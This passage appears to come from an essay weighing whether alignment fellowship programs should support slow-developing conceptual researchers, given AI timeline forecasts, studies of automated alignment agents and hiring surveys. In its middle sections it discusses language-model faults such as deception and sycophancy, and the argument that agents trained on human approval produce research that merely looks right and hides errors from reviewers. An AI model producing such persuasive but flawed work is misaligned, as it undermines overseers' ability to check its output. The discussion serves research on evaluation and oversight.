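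The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasts are much too fast. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter real tasks than benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' models predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published comparable detail. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

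The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have generally expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies have. But participants in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks.

None of these forecasts is about when AI will be good at conceptual alignment research. A company might prefer AI researchers to the best human team because the AIs run experiments so quickly, even if they are poor at interpreting the results.

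If a program can't tell which forecasters are right, picking a row in the middle of the table can overstate how good a slow developer must be. Suppose the program gives an 80% chance to a fast world, where human conceptual work has a 5% chance of still mattering in three years, and a 20% chance to a slow world, where it has an 80% chance. The overall chance that it still matters is 20%, and in that row of the table a slow developer must be 3.0 times as good. But in this mixture 1.8 times is enough, because most of the useful years either person can expect are in the slow world.

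That result assumes a useful year is worth the same in both worlds. If the danger is close and few people are working on it, a year of good research in the fast world may be worth much more. If it is worth ten times as much, the slow developer has to be 3.9 times as good. So people who agree about the forecasts can still disagree about whom to support.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

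AI agents can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten common faults of language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

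The agents made progress on all ten faults. In each case the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

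Another of their tests is more relevant to people whose main contribution is ideas. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for faults like these, an experienced researcher's suggestion about where to begin seems to add little. The agents still depended on human thinking, since they had read the published literature and mostly stayed close to it. In the work on telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on an existing paper.

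The agents could try 150 methods because a program scored each one. No program can score a new statement of the shutdown problem. An expert who spent two hours reading each of 150 proposed definitions would need 300 hours, nearly all the mentor time in the earlier comparison of long and short trials, and experts might still disagree. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose measurable faults and say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody first has to work out what the fault is and what would count as evidence of it, which is conceptual work.

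Mathematics is more exposed to automation than the rest of conceptual research, because a computer can check a proof. In *AI #196*, Zvi reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If AI can do that, a person who would take three years to become good at proving theorems about alignment is a poor investment. Someone who would become good at choosing the theorems' assumptions is a better one, since a checked proof doesn't show that its assumptions describe a real AI system.

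### Will AI learn to do the conceptual part late?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the strongest recent reasons to think AI will be slow to become trustworthy at conceptual work. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce research that looks right to people. Any remaining mistakes will tend to be those people are worst at noticing. Agents may also make mistakes no human would make, which reviewers don't know to look for.

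Combining results is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of an agent have the same training. The person combining the evidence has no experiment that measures how much the papers have in common.

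A year earlier, Carlsmith accepted that conceptual research is harder to evaluate but gave what is still the best reply. AI can first automate experimental alignment research, which people are fairly good at judging, and the automated researchers can then do a huge amount of work on better ways to check AI's output, including its conceptual output. Carlsmith also observes that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided must already believe that people can recognise a good solution. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because the same problems hold back automation in other fields.

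The August study supports the first step of this plan, since its agents succeeded at experimental alignment work, but it doesn't test the second. Bowkis and colleagues explain why the second step could fail. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller questions often leaves some on which experts still disagree, and current methods can't satisfactorily combine the answers when their errors are related. Carlsmith himself thinks the plan could plausibly fail, partly because there may not be enough time to carry it out.

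If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the field may need people in 2029 mainly to judge conceptual research that AI has produced. They compare this role to that of a funding body assessing the results of a grant. A slow developer who had spent three years on the subject might be good at this even without having produced a major result. An unfamiliar thinker might be especially useful, because Bowkis and colleagues say that shared biases can lead human reviewers to make related errors. But they warn that some AI-generated arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow, and companies might act on AI's flawed conceptual work long before 2029.

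### What employers want and what the problem needs

MATS interviewed people in the field in 2024 and found that few organisations wanted to hire Connectors, although many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the available jobs and funding. In a comment on the write-up, yams said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Academics valued Connectors more than AI companies and small organisations did.

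By late 2025 expectations were changing. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, mostly about technical work. Organisations still preferred Iterators for immediate hiring, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily running of experiments. Teichman later commented that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of the two types, or at least for Iterators with exceptional judgement about what to work on.

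This is a synthesis of impressions and doesn't count how many organisations held each view. Some of the apparent change may also come from a change in definition, since the 2024 account described Connectors as linking theory with experiment, while the 2025 account defines them as people who create entirely new research paradigms. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't expressly assessed this.

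Even if the prediction is right, it is mainly a reason to favour people who are nearly ready. Two years after the interviews is late 2027, and a slow developer who starts now would finish two years after that. The organisations also had too few senior people to train juniors, so they wanted researchers who could work with little supervision. Some said three-month fellowships were often too short to show who could do that, which supports longer trials. But others wanted four-week trials to assess four or five times as many candidates.

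Job openings are a poor measure of how many conceptual researchers the alignment problem needs. One reader of the 2024 interviews said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A small organisation built around one Connector's ideas may turn away someone with a competing theory, even if that theory is right. A new theory would probably need a new organisation, and yams and colleagues deliberately said little about who might start one. Employers are also unlikely to advertise for someone to notice that ten reassuring papers share the same doubtful assumption.

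A shortage of good ideas also doesn't mean that training more aspiring Connectors will produce them. Refine, for example, produced no radically different research agenda. Aspiring Connectors with no employer need some other income while they try to develop good ideas.

### Nearly ready people or insurance

A program that finds the November forecasts convincing has the strongest case for concentrating on nearly ready people. Its fellows could contribute in 2027, while people who need three years to develop would probably be ready too late. Slow developers are also the hardest people to identify by screening, so many of the places reserved for them would go to people who never become good researchers.

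Shimi gave a related reason for stopping Refine. He wrote in Conjecture's account of the program that creating new researchers leaves the hard questions about alignment to the next generation. He thought that might be right for a problem with longer timelines, because the early effort would have time to compound. Even with short timelines, it might have been his best option without ideas of his own. But he had a research plan he considered promising and neglected, and training others took time away from it. A mentor without such a plan gives up less by taking on a slow developer.

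The case for keeping some places for slow developers is that the fast forecasts may be wrong. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than superintelligence in 2027 would allow, but also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Political decisions could also lengthen timelines. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, whom MATS gave as an example of a Connector, now predicts very rapid progress and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If governments or companies did pause, the field would have more use for people who had already spent a year or two learning to think about the problem.

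A program could instead wait until 2028, see which forecasts were right, and begin training slow developers then, so that they would be ready in 2031. If human conceptual work still matters, starting now gains about two years, and the program has to decide how much those years are worth.

Slow developers would be worth supporting more often if the support were cheap. At $5,000 a month, three years of full-time support costs $180,000 per person. If the person kept their job and met an adviser for an hour a month, the adviser would spend 36 hours over three years, as much time as one and a half short trials take. The person would probably develop more slowly, but they would lose less if AI overtook them, and a program could support several people this way without taking many places from those who are nearly ready.
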